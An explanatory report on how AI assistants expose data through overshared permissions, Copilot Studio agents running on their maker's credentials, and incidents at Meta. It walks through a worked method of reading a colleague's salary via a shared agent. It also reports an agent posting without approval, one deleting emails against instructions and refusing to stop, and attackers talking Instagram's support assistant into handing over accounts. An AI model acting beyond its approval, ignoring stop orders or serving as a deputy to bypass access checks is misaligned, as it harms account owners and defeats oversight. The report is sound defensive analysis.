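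The label limits how widely the owner can open the workspace. According to Johnson, a site labeled General can be public inside the company, which puts "Everyone except external users" on its access list, but Confidential and Highly Confidential sites must be private. An owner can still overshare a private site, but not by choosing the wrong privacy setting. Microsoft also gives each site's document library a default label matching the site's, which addresses the problem of unlabeled files in a Confidential site, at least for new files.

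Every six months, a full-time employee has to confirm that each shared workspace is correctly labeled and still needed, and that the list of people with access is "accurate and necessary". Unconfirmed workspaces may be deleted, although Microsoft keeps an archive in case someone wants them back. A check like this should catch Omar's leftover membership if the workspace's owner reads the list, but an owner with thirty workspaces to confirm may be tempted to skip it.

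Microsoft also prefers that employees share files through company-wide links rather than with large security groups, though it concedes that security staff may find this counterintuitive. It reasons that employees who didn't know exactly who needed a file used to share it with a large group, and anyone in the group could then come across it through search or Copilot. A company-wide link avoids this. In the worked example, sending a link to 12 managers would have added at most 480 pairs instead of 39,600. The advantage disappears if one of the managers posts the link where the whole company can click on it, so Microsoft doesn't allow these links for Highly Confidential items.

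Microsoft staff also report on files and sites that have both broad access and a sensitive label, and they look specifically for sites that share Highly Confidential data with more than 5,000 users. They can then require the owners to fix what they find. The 5,000-user threshold keeps the list short enough to act on, but it would miss a Highly Confidential site that 4,000 people can open. When automated checks find sensitive content in a file, Microsoft assigns the problem to whoever last modified it and may quarantine the file if that person does nothing.

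This guide is the most detailed account here of a large company auditing itself, and other companies could copy the procedure. Johnson says Microsoft tracks how many of its sites and items are overshared and how the number changes over time. The guide is good evidence of what an audit involves, but only weak evidence that this one works, because it doesn't give those counts and Microsoft sells the tools.

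### What the scans found

Security companies have published figures from scans of their customers' files. The best-known come from Varonis, which sells data security software. Its *State of Data Security Report* (2025) analyzed 1,000 organizations with a total of nearly 10 billion files and other cloud resources. It found that 90% of the organizations had sensitive files "exposed to all employees via M365 Copilot", and that the average organization had more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to all staff. Only one in ten organizations had labeled files.

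Varonis scanned permissions, so its 90% figure is better read as the share of organizations where Copilot could use at least one sensitive file to answer any employee. The phrase "via M365 Copilot" suggests that Copilot had shown people these files, which a permissions scan can't establish. One forgotten folder is enough to put a company in the 90%, so the figure is plausible but not very informative. The average of 25,000 folders would be more alarming if it were typical, but a few enormous organizations could have raised it, and Varonis gives no median.

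*Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026), from Cyera, another data security company, draws on the company's assessments of "hundreds" of Microsoft 365 environments. It reports that a typical environment has more than 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee. The similar Varonis figure counts folders, each of which can hold hundreds of files, so the two results could be very far apart.

Cyera also found that 97% of sensitive data had no sensitivity label and that 83% of the existing labels were wrong or too weak. If that is even roughly typical, Copilot restrictions that depend on labels miss most of the data they are meant to protect. Cyera adds that about 40% of file *types* can't carry a label, but a few paragraphs later it refers to "the 40% of files that labels can never reach". These are different claims, because a company might use dozens of obscure file types and still keep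 nearly everything in Word and Excel.

The most quoted number about Copilot itself comes from Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025), which reported that Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per customer between January and June 2025. Concentric AI, which sells data security software, described its customers as a representative set from six industries but didn't say how many there were. It removed outliers and also excluded values below 1,000, assuming that customers with such low values had already fixed the problem. Excluding those low values raises the averages.

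The three million figure is also hard to interpret because the report doesn't define "accessed". The same customers averaged a little more than 3,000 user interactions with Copilot, which works out at roughly 1,000 sensitive records per interaction, far more than the handful of passages an assistant normally retrieves. Concentric AI's platform was therefore probably counting something much broader than files whose contents reached an employee. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) added to the confusion by changing "accessed" to "has access to" in its headline and calling the study a survey, although the data came from scanning software.

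Concentric AI's figures on sharing are more useful, but the report describes them inconsistently. It first says that 57% of the records organizations shared with their whole workforce contained sensitive information. It then reverses the fraction, saying that organizations in three industries shared more than half of their sensitive records company-wide. If a company with 10,000 sensitive records shared 100 records with everyone, 57 of them sensitive, then 57% of the shared records would be sensitive, but the company would have shared only 0.57% of its sensitive records.

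None of the three companies knew what access each customer had intended, which is the difficult part of an audit. They therefore had to count a file as exposed if it looked sensitive and many people could open it. The files they counted include both salary tables and phone lists.

The scans are still useful because they measured real permissions, whereas a survey records what an administrator believes about them. All three companies also found widespread oversharing, which would be surprising if there were hardly any. It seems safe to conclude that most large organizations have some sensitive files open to all staff, but the number of such files in a typical company is much less certain.

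### What the surveys asked

Administrators' own accounts suggest that many organizations manage permissions poorly. In Syskit's survey of US and UK organizations with at least 500 employees, only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions before deploying an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, and 41% left SharePoint sites open to all staff without restrictions. While 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, just 4% could produce a complete access report for an outside auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. An hour is a demanding deadline, but administrators who always know who has access should be able to meet it.

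CoreView, which also studies Microsoft 365 security and governance, announced in July 2026 that 66% of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential SharePoint data. The figure apparently comes from CoreView's *2026 State of Microsoft 365 Security Report* (2026), which is described as a survey of 279 IT and security leaders. Most respondents were in North America, according to SecurityBrief.

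Two sources define a second CoreView figure, 73%, differently. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 73% of those who delayed or cancelled did so because AI could surface confidential information from inside the organization. CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that 73% are concerned that AI is *already* surfacing such information. If Palmer's version is right, about 48% of the sample (0.66 × 0.73) delayed or cancelled for this reason, and the headline overstates the role of confidentiality by attributing all 66% to it.

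Two months later, a much larger pair of surveys found that full Copilot deployments had risen from 29% to 56% of organizations in a year. *Over 75% of Organizations Experience Microsoft 365 Governance Issues* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that ShareGate, a governance specialist, questioned nearly 1,800 IT professionals and leaders in nine countries. This doesn't contradict CoreView's findings, because a company that postponed its rollout in January could have finished it by August. "Delayed or cancelled" covers both three-month pauses and permanent refusals, and the growth in deployments suggests that many of the delays were short.

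In ShareGate's survey, 29% of organizations reported that AI had already surfaced sensitive internal data that the tool should not have been able to access. This is the best survey evidence here that AI tools actually surface overexposed data. However, the question did not specify who saw the data. A respondent could answer yes if Copilot quoted a restricted file to an employee who was entitled to read it, but the company had meant to keep that file out of AI tools altogether.

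Surveys about AI agents produce higher numbers but are less relevant. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers an Enterprise Management Associates study of 202 technology and security leaders. The 65% combines 29% who reported a measurable impact on the organization with 35.6% who caught a near miss before it did material harm. TechInformed adds that the respondents came from organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

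Acting out of scope covers much more than helping an employee bypass an access rule. It might also include emailing the wrong customer or cleaning up a database without being asked. Survey results also depend heavily on the question asked. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions, while just over a third of EMA's respondents knew of no out-of-scope action.

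EMA carried out its study for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. Mascellino reports that 94% of respondents were "at least somewhat confident" that their agents had no more access than they needed, while only 32.7% applied least privilege when giving agents access. In its own announcement, Cequence describes the 94% as "confident", a small change that makes the gap between belief and practice look wider. Cequence's products are meant to close that gap.

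Most of the companies behind these numbers have an interest in persuading customers that they need a clean-up. Varonis's report ends by offering a free risk assessment, and Cyera's announcement offers a free scan. Sellers of governance software can make this case both to customers who are rushing into Copilot and to those who are holding back. A company can make the problem look worse without inventing data, by picking a sample that is likely to have problems, a definition that catches more files, or the most frightening figure for the headline. Varonis, for instance, imagines an insurer with 2,000 employees who each enter 20 prompts a day, and concludes that it faces over 200,000 chances a week for sensitive data to be exposed. That figure counts every prompt as a chance of a leak, even a request to shorten an email.

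### From exposed files to misused ones

In the worked example, 39,760 pairs should not exist. If Omar asks Copilot about one colleague's pay and it quotes one spreadsheet, the misuse involves one of those pairs, and if nobody asks, it involves none. An exposed file causes this kind of harm only when someone without a proper reason receives its contents, which a permissions scan can't detect.

Syskit's respondents came closer to reporting harm. Nine in ten said their organization had experienced, or suspected it had experienced, a security incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive permissions in the past two years, but only 39% had confirmed one. The question covered Microsoft 365 in general, so the answers could include incidents that didn't involve an assistant, such as an outsider getting in through a badly configured account.

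To measure misuse, a company needs records of who asked, which files the assistant used and what it returned. Many companies don't have comparable records for their agents. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. About a quarter had seen an agent access data that it shouldn't have. The true share could be higher, since a company with incomplete records may report no incidents because it couldn't see them.

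Data protection assessments and government trials of Copilot could provide more independent evidence, because the public bodies that run them don't sell clean-up software. To measure misuse in a trial, evaluators would have to record which files supported each answer, then ask the files' owners whether the employee should have seen them. They would also need a comparison group that used ordinary keyword search on the same files.

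## Copilot Studio agents that run on their creator's credentials

Priya could build an agent that signs in to the payroll database as her, then share it with Omar and others who have no access to that database. Omar could then use the agent to read a colleague's salary, even if the company had corrected every faulty file permission that an audit found. The database's access list would still be correct, so a permissions audit would find nothing wrong with it. This is route B, in which the assistant has wider access than the person using it.

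Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no code, lets agents run on their creator's credentials, and Microsoft documents the risk. Microsoft says that over 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents built with low-code or no-code tools, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the agents sign in as the person who built them.

### Building and sharing an agent

Microsoft calls the person who builds an agent its maker. Priya would write instructions for the agent, such as "answer questions about paydays and pay grades", then point it to reference material and add tools. A tool is a single operation the agent can perform through a connector, such as reading a record or sending an email. *Inside Copilot Studio*, a technical study by the security company BeyondTrust, reports that more than 1,000 connectors are available.

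To add a tool, Priya chooses a connector and an operation. If she has no connection to that system yet, she creates one by signing in, as Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools* explains. She may also have to decide how the agent fills in the tool's inputs. She can set an input by hand or leave it on "Dynamically fill with AI", which has the model work it out from the conversation. If the payroll tool takes an employee's name and Priya leaves that input to the model, the person chatting with the agent effectively chooses whose record it fetches.

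The "Credentials to use" setting determines whose sign-in the tool uses. End-user credentials sign it in as whoever is talking to the agent, while maker-provided credentials sign it in as Priya for everyone.

Priya can then share the agent with individual colleagues, a security group or everyone in the organization. According to Microsoft's *Share agents with other users*, Copilot Studio doesn't email the whole company about a new agent, so makers send a link to the people they want to use it. People who can only chat with the agent can't see or change how it works.

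In a payroll system with role-based access control, only an administrator can give Omar the payroll role. But when Priya shares an agent that uses her credentials, she passes on part of her payroll access without asking an administrator. She controls who may chat with the agent, and therefore who can get payroll data through it.

### Omar's question

Suppose Priya has chosen maker-provided credentials for the agent and shared it with the whole company because people keep asking her when payday is. Omar opens it in Teams and asks what a colleague earns.

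Omar has signed in to Teams with his work account, so Copilot Studio receives his question under his own name. It confirms that he may chat with the agent, which Priya has shared with everyone. The model selects the payroll tool and fills in the colleague's name. The connector then signs in to the payroll database through Priya's connection. The database confirms that Priya may read the record and returns it. The model puts the figure in its reply.

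Both checks gave the correct result, because Omar is allowed to use the agent and Priya is allowed to read the salary. But no system checked whether Omar is allowed to read the salary. The database couldn't, because the connector passed it only Priya's sign-in.

With end-user credentials, the request proceeds as before until the agent tries to use the payroll tool. Microsoft says the agent then asks the user to sign in to the service, unless an existing session, such as the one in Teams, already authenticates them. Omar has no payroll account, so his request fails at this step. If he had an account that could read only his own payslips, the database would return only those.

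| | End-user credentials | Priya's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| User known to Copilot Studio | Omar | Omar |
| User known to the payroll database | Omar, if he can sign in at all | Priya |
| Result | No salary | Salary returned |
| User in Microsoft's record of the chat | Omar | Omar |
| User in the payroll database's log | Omar, if it logs failed attempts | Priya |

The choice of credentials also affects what an investigator can find out later. Microsoft says that when a connector acts with the user's own permissions, audit logs attribute the action to the user and identify the agent involved. If the agent uses Priya's credentials instead, the payroll database can log only the account that signed in. It would record that Priya looked up one employee's salary, which she does every working day, so the entry would not stand out.

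Omar's name is in a separate log. According to Microsoft, the audit log in Purview records the user, the agent, the time and an identifier for the conversation. It leaves out the text of the chat, but another part of Purview tries to retrieve both the text and links to the resources the agent used. Microsoft also automatically records agents' use of connectors. An investigator could therefore match Priya's entry in the payroll log with a chat that Omar had in the same minute.

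That requires somebody to suspect the entry first, and the records may be incomplete. Microsoft excludes some channels from logging, Copilot Studio can't record audit events for users without a Microsoft 365 license, and a company can choose to keep chat text for zero days. Priya has reason to worry too, because if an auditor notices an odd run of salary lookups, the payroll log will show them under her name.

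### Microsoft's warnings

Microsoft warns in its documentation that maker credentials could lead to oversharing of "data or capabilities", because a user might obtain information or perform actions that the company reserves for the maker.

In February 2026, Microsoft's security staff published a post on ten common agent misconfigurations they had observed at organizations. One is "author authentication", an older name for maker-provided credentials. According to the post, it leads to privilege escalation (gaining rights beyond those the company assigned) and bypasses separation of duties.

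These agents can also undermine separation of duties in a way that is easily missed. Suppose Priya's agent can also prepare a pay run, and her supervisor, who approves pay runs, uses the agent to prepare one and then approves it. The payroll system records Priya as the preparer and the supervisor as the approver. This satisfies the system's rule requiring two different names, but the supervisor did both steps. The control fails even if neither of them intended fraud.

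Such an agent can do only what its tools allow, so the post slightly exaggerates when it says that every user "inherits the maker's permissions". If Priya gave hers only a payroll tool, Omar couldn't use it to read her mail. Within what each tool allows, the limit is Priya's own rights, which can grow. If the company promotes her and lets her see executives' pay, her agent may be able to fetch it too, even if nobody changes the agent's settings.

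Several of the other misconfigurations make this one worse. Makers share agents with the whole company because it is quick. They also forget about agents they no longer use. Anyone with access can still call a published agent, and a forgotten tool with maker credentials can still carry out privileged operations. Some agents keep running after their owner has left. In Microsoft's example, someone on a support team connects an agent to an internal database and lets people use it without signing in, assuming that only colleagues will. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten misconfigurations in this one simple agent.

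Microsoft writes that its staff "repeatedly see" small, well-meant choices of this kind turn into security gaps. Its post gives no number of agents or customers, so it is poor evidence of how common such agents are. The post also promotes Defender, Microsoft's security software. But a company has little to gain from inventing weaknesses in its own product, and the mechanism follows from how the setting works, so the post is good evidence that such agents exist at real companies.

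Administrators can check their own company with the ready-made Defender searches that the post points to. Some list published agents with author authentication, and others find unused connections of this type or maker credentials attached to tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI systems to other software. A company that audits only its SharePoint permissions would miss all of these.

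### Which setting is the default?

A new tool's default credentials matter because a maker in a hurry may never look at the setting. Published accounts disagree about what the default is, and Microsoft's February post is itself inconsistent. It explains that makers may use author authentication because it is "the default setting of certain tools", but two paragraphs later it says Copilot Studio configures tools to use end-user credentials by default.

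According to Microsoft's documentation, connectors use end-user credentials by default, as do flows, which are automated sequences of steps that an agent can start. The exception is the computer use tool, which lets an agent operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It uses maker-provided credentials by default, and Microsoft warns that anyone using a shared agent with this setting can act with the maker's access on the machine. This exception is serious because a person's signed-in computer may give access to far more than a single connector does.

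Agents that start automatically in response to an event, such as an incoming email, also use their maker's credentials. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* says that makers see a warning about this before they publish such an agent.

BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged accounts, describes the default differently. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, one of its researchers, said in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio "defaults to the creator's own credentials for a tool's connection" and that least privilege is therefore "the exception rather than the rule". In its own publication, BeyondTrust says more cautiously that Copilot Studio "often selects" maker-provided credentials as the default.

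For that publication, BeyondTrust's research team spent months reverse engineering Copilot Studio. The team worked out how agents connect to other systems by combining sign-in logs with data on which permissions Microsoft's applications hold in advance. This is a sensible way to study the architecture, but it doesn't test which credentials a new tool starts with. The evidence on that question is a screenshot of maker credentials in use for one connection and the team's statement that it sees maker credentials "time and again". The team doesn't give the number of agents it examined or the share that used maker credentials, so BeyondTrust has no published figure to support the claim that least privilege is the exception.

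Some of the disagreement probably comes from changes to the product. Zenity (2024) wrote in notes for a Black Hat security conference talk that maker credentials had been the default "for many months" and were still a popular choice. A later change may explain a question Duffy (2026) asked on Microsoft's support site on January 5, in *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*. Duffy recalled that a few weeks earlier, Copilot had prompted for approval to publish an agent with the maker's credentials. Now it prompted each colleague to sign in instead. This is one user's memory of one connector, but it suggests that Microsoft was still changing this behavior in late 2025.

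For ordinary connectors, then, Microsoft's account describes the current product more accurately, and Maxwell-Stewart's unqualified statement is too broad. BeyondTrust may have worked with an older version or with tools that have a different default.

Copilot Studio lets makers choose either kind of credentials unless an administrator intervenes, so the safe default offers limited protection. Before publication, Copilot Studio scans each agent and warns makers who have switched to maker-provided credentials or shared the agent with everyone. Priya would see both warnings, but she may well click through them because the agent didn't work for her colleagues until she changed the setting. The people responsible for the payroll database may hear nothing. Microsoft's February post says security teams rarely get a signal when somebody creates a risky agent.

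### Why makers share their access

Duffy's case shows why someone would change the setting on purpose. Duffy had built an agent that answered questions using data from ServiceNow, which companies use to manage support requests and other internal work. Duffy's account had read-only access to ServiceNow. The rest of the team had no access and wouldn't be getting any, so they couldn't get past the agent's sign-in prompt. Duffy wanted them to be able to get its answers in Copilot or Teams.

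Duffy wrote that a reply from Microsoft's support staff was wrong. Eight days after asking, Duffy reported a coworker's solution, which was to change "Credentials to use" to maker-provided credentials. A moderator marked this as the recommended answer.

The request was innocent. The team needed some information for its work, and one member, Duffy, could already read it. Without the agent, the others would presumably have asked Duffy to look it up, and few companies would object to that. An agent saves everyone time. It could also expose less than giving each colleague a ServiceNow account, the obvious alternative. An account lets someone browse whatever it can open, while a well-designed tool might return only the status of a particular request.

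Pentyala (2025), who writes tutorials on Microsoft's business software, gives a similar reason. Some employees need to submit or view records in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, but lack direct permissions there. An agent could let them file a record without letting them browse everyone else's.

Microsoft recommends author authentication for low-risk uses, such as finding the phone number of the support team for a postal code or getting a weather forecast, where the whole company can have access to the information without harm.

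Duffy's agent is riskier than the weather example and less risky than the payroll one. Read-only access prevents the kind of damage in Hardy's story, where a confused deputy overwrote billing records, but it doesn't prevent disclosure. Priya's access could expose salaries even if it were read-only. Support requests can also contain private details, such as why an employee needs a special chair or whose account the company is about to close. Whether Duffy's agent was safe depends on which records it could fetch and who else could chat with it. Duffy described the access as sufficient "for the purposes of this tool" and didn't mention asking whoever was responsible for ServiceNow at the company, who would have been better placed to judge the risk.

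### Blocking maker credentials

Administrators can use the admin center for Power Platform, the product family that includes Copilot Studio, to control which credentials makers can choose. They can allow end-user credentials, maker-provided credentials or both. The setting applies to one environment (a separate workspace with its own agents, data and policies) or a group of environments.

If an administrator allows only end-user credentials, the restriction applies to existing agents as well as new ones. Microsoft warns that every tool in the environment switches at once, so people who start a new conversation will have to sign in to each service the agent uses. The restriction also covers flows the agent starts. Omar would get a sign-in prompt he couldn't satisfy, so he wouldn't learn the salary.

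This control stayed in preview, the stage at which Microsoft lets customers try unfinished features, for almost a year. Microsoft (2025) announced it in May 2025 at Build, its developer conference, as a way to prevent oversharing with people who lack access to an agent's data. Microsoft then told customers in a notice that the preview would begin in early August and general availability would follow that fall. Microsoft's release plan and *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), a roadmap entry published in July, later listed September 3, 2025, for the preview and August 2026 for general availability. Microsoft's last notice gave August 25, 2026, as the date for general availability. None of these sources explained the delay. Companies that avoid unfinished features in their security settings had to wait until general availability to use the control.

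The restriction is also off by default, so it protects only companies whose administrators know about it and turn it on. Microsoft describes this as flexibility for customers. It may also have wanted to avoid breaking agents that already worked, because the restriction has a drawback.

That drawback mainly affects agents that run without anyone present. Suppose Priya has a second agent that checks every Friday night for new employees with missing bank details and emails her a list. Without her stored credentials, somebody would have to sign in each time the agent used a tool, and nobody is there on Friday night. Microsoft says that agents that have scheduled or autonomous triggers, or that try to run in the background, will fail in that case.

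cloudscout.one's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* reproduces a Microsoft announcement that seems to offer a way around this. From June 2025, several people could share an agent with a trigger, and each could supply their own credentials for it. But Microsoft's documentation for the restriction still says that every trigger must involve an active user, so a company should expect Priya's Friday check to stop working.

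The restriction also blocks other stored credentials, including API keys, which are passwords that one program uses to identify itself to another. A weather agent that uses an API key could also fail, even though it exposes nothing private. Duffy's colleagues would lose their agent because they have no ServiceNow accounts to sign in with.

The setting applies to each environment separately, so a company could block maker credentials wherever people share agents and allow them in another environment for unattended agents that nobody else can chat with. Microsoft similarly suggests using the restriction, together with limits on sharing, in sensitive environments where makers share agents with other people.

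A more precise control would stop people from sharing an agent that uses its maker's credentials, but still let the maker run it. Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes such a feature, planned for preview in July 2026 and general availability in September. It would keep Omar from using the payroll agent without stopping the Friday check, as long as Priya didn't share the Friday agent. It wouldn't help Duffy, who needed to share an agent.

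A company can also give the agent its own account. For services where sharing causes problems, Microsoft suggests a service principal, which is an account for software, or a shared identity that belongs to no particular user. Microsoft also recommends agents with their own identity and assigned permissions for scheduled tasks and background work.

Such an account acts for everyone who uses the agent, so the database still can't distinguish Omar's requests from Priya's. However, an administrator can restrict the account to what the agent needs. For the payday agent, that might be the payroll calendar and the table of pay grades, but not individual salaries. The account also wouldn't gain new rights when Priya got promoted. But if an administrator gave it broad access to save time, Omar could get the salary just as he did through Priya's account.

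The table compares these choices for Omar, for Duffy's colleagues and for the Friday check.

| Choice | Can Omar get the salary? | Can Duffy's colleagues use the agent? | Does the Friday check run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow maker credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allow only end-user credentials | No | No | No |
| Stop people sharing agents that use maker credentials | No | No | Yes, if Priya doesn't share it |
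| Give each agent its own narrow account | No | Yes | Yes |

The narrow account does best in every column, but it takes the most work. Somebody has to decide which records each agent needs, create an account that can access only those records, and review it when the agent changes. Priya probably can't do this herself, because she isn't an administrator of the payroll system. She can choose maker-provided credentials with one click, which helps explain why makers use them.

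### How other products choose the identity

Employees can also create and share simpler agents in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, and Microsoft says these leave out information from sources that the person using the agent may not open. If Priya shared one of these agents with Omar and it relied on a restricted payroll spreadsheet, he would get nothing from the spreadsheet. An employee who has learned from the Copilot app that sharing an agent is harmless could easily assume the same in Copilot Studio, where whether sharing is harmless depends on a setting for each tool.

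Company knowledge in ChatGPT is closer to using end-user credentials, because connected apps have separate sign-ins. Gemini Enterprise can work more like an agent with its own account, if the forum explanation of the exposed BigQuery table was right. In that case, no employee had shared a sign-in, but the database would still have checked the agent's permissions instead of the user's. The safety of a shared assistant therefore depends on which account each connected system checks, even if that account doesn't belong to an employee.

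## Incidents in which assistants changed access or acted with excess rights

Meta and Amazon have confirmed three incidents in which AI systems helped open up restricted data, hand over accounts or take down a service. Microsoft's warnings about risky agents, by contrast, do not name any company harmed by one. The three incidents are also better documented than the anonymous complaints about Copilot, although the companies and the press disagree about how much the AI was to blame. None of the published accounts describes an employee deliberately using an assistant to get past an access rule.

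### Meta's Sev 1 incident

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyze it. The Information, which broke the story after seeing internal messages and an incident report, compared the tool to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that act on a person's behalf.

According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an AI agent at Meta posted a reply on a forum without an engineer's approval. Only the engineer should have seen the reply. It contained wrong advice, which an employee followed. For almost two hours afterward, Meta staff could see company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level.

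Meta hasn't published the advice or said what the employee changed. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* says Meta's internal report also listed other, unspecified issues that led to the breach, so the bad advice may not have been enough to cause it on its own.

Accounts of the agent's role differ. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off Script* says that the agent "autonomously exposed" proprietary code, business strategies and user-related datasets. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) also blames a "rogue AI agent". But Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that "the agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question". By that account, a person exposed the data by following the agent's advice.

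Clayton's version is more convincing, even though Meta has an obvious reason to prefer a story about one careless engineer. Engadget and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* both drew on The Information's reporting and say that a second employee acted on the advice. ComplexDiscovery relied on the same reporting, so it isn't independent evidence for a different sequence. The confusion may come from The Information's opening sentence, which says the agent took "action without approval" that led to the exposure, but that action was posting the reply.

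In the Meta incident, the agent needed only the ability to post on a forum. The employee who followed its advice used their own authority to make the change, and nobody had asked for access to the data. These known facts don't fit VentureBeat's description of the incident as an example of a confused deputy. VentureBeat based that description on the agent holding valid credentials throughout, but acknowledged that nobody had publicly explained the exposure in forensic detail.

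No employee is reported to have sought the access. The engineer wanted an analysis, and the colleague wanted a technical problem solved. Engadget cited a source who said there was no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access or made the data public, though Engadget suggested this might have been luck. Meta's assurance that "no user data was mishandled" doesn't cover the company data that was also exposed.

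For those two hours, staff had permissions that were too broad, much as Omar did in route A. An audit every six months would almost certainly miss a two-hour mistake.

Clayton said the engineer who acted on the advice could have prevented the incident by knowing better or making other checks. The post was labeled as AI-generated, and the employee's reply showed that they knew this. But such a label only identifies the source of the advice and doesn't show whether the advice is correct. Clayton also argued that a human could have given the same bad advice. The Verge accepted this but noted that a human might have tested it further before sharing it.

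Requiring approval before the agent posted would have given the first engineer a chance to catch the error. The engineer might still have missed it, since people often ask an agent about things they don't know themselves. A more reliable control would be for a second person or an automated test to check any change that widens access to sensitive data before it takes effect. That would catch a bad change whether the idea came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual.

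Limiting the agent to the engineer's permissions would probably have made no difference, because the engineer could presumably post on the forum too. The Decoder reports that a month earlier, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, despite clear instructions not to, and carried on when told to stop. The same limit would not have helped Yue, because she was allowed to delete those emails.

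### The Instagram support assistant

Meta's other incident involved a support assistant that could reset passwords. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that outsiders had taken over Instagram accounts by asking the assistant to attach a new email address. The assistant did so without confirming that the outsiders owned the accounts.

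Meta told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 20,225 people. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31. The stolen accounts included the Obama White House's dormant account and those of the beauty retailer Sephora and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Some attackers posted pro-Iranian images. Others took short, desirable account names, which hackers claimed had a resale value of more than half a million dollars (Krebs on Security, 2026).

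*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports a larger total of about 34,000 affected accounts, based on internal Meta documents. Of these, 20,000 were breached and more than 3,500 had their user names changed. The remaining 14,000 may include accounts where an attacker reset the password but couldn't log in.

The number of stolen accounts could be slightly lower than 20,225. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that its count for the state was an upper bound because some logins may have come from the real owners. Meta probably counted the national total the same way.

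### The missing check

According to the letter, Meta's system didn't properly check whether the email address given in a password reset request was already on record for the account. It sent reset links to addresses that had no connection with the accounts, instead of rejecting the requests.

Krebs on Security describes a video in which the assistant sent a one-time code to the new address before allowing a reset. The code verified only that the requester could read mail at an address they had just supplied, not that they had any connection to the account.

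Meta wrote that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". But in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift called the incident a "foundational architecture failure" in which Meta had given the model privileged actions "without privileged access controls".

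Meta and Westnedge largely agree about where the fault was. A language model shouldn't decide whether an address belongs to an account, because ordinary software can check this reliably. Meta's explanation is less persuasive as a defense of the product, because the company chose to let the assistant start password resets, and a test with an unregistered address should have revealed the bug before customers used the assistant.

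The attackers asked for what they wanted in the chat, so Willison (2026) was right that the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, although experts who spoke to Reuters classed it that way. A filter for planted text could have let the attackers' requests through, as it would Omar's.

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, compared the assistant to human support staff, whom callers can also trick into giving them access. A person on a help desk might indeed have made the same change. But persuasion works only if the person or assistant can make an exception. If the system had compared the addresses, the attacker would not have received a reset link, however convincing the story.

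Hardy's term "confused deputy" fits this case well, and Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) also treats it as one. The attackers had no authority over the accounts, so they got the assistant to use Meta's authority. They did this deliberately and benefited at the expense of the accounts' owners.

### Why the requester's sign-in wasn't enough

The attackers were outsiders, but like Omar in route B, they could get the assistant to do something they couldn't do themselves.

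A company might let its help desk assistant reset employees' passwords. If that assistant had the same flaw, Omar could take over Priya's account and, unless another check stopped him, open everything she can. This could do more damage than misusing an agent that only looks up salaries, because he would no longer be limited to the agent's tools.

End-user credentials, the remedy for many Copilot Studio agents, don't work for account recovery because someone who is locked out has no working sign-in to give the assistant. The assistant therefore has to use its own authority and needs another way to establish who is asking.

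Checking the address against the account's records would have stopped the Instagram attack, but it would also turn away owners who had lost access to their old email account. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog that lists relinking a lost email address among the assistant's intended tasks. Those owners need another form of proof, or a person who can review their case. Users whose accounts were stolen told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a person.

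Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, protected users who had turned it on. Meta said attackers could log in after a reset only if the owner had not enabled it, and the hackers who published the video also said their method failed against accounts that had it. It worked because the assistant could replace the password but couldn't supply the second proof. Its weakness was that it was optional. A company can require it for all staff, but this would not help if the help desk assistant could also reset the second factor.

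### Meta's response

Meta says it disabled the support tool on May 31, the day it found the attack, and cancelled the reset links that the faulty code had produced. It also required the owners of affected accounts to prove their identity before logging in again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw describe a more limited response, in which Meta decided to pause one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat", and "leave all products on". This fits the letter if the experiment was the only route to the faulty code, but the public record doesn't show whether it was.

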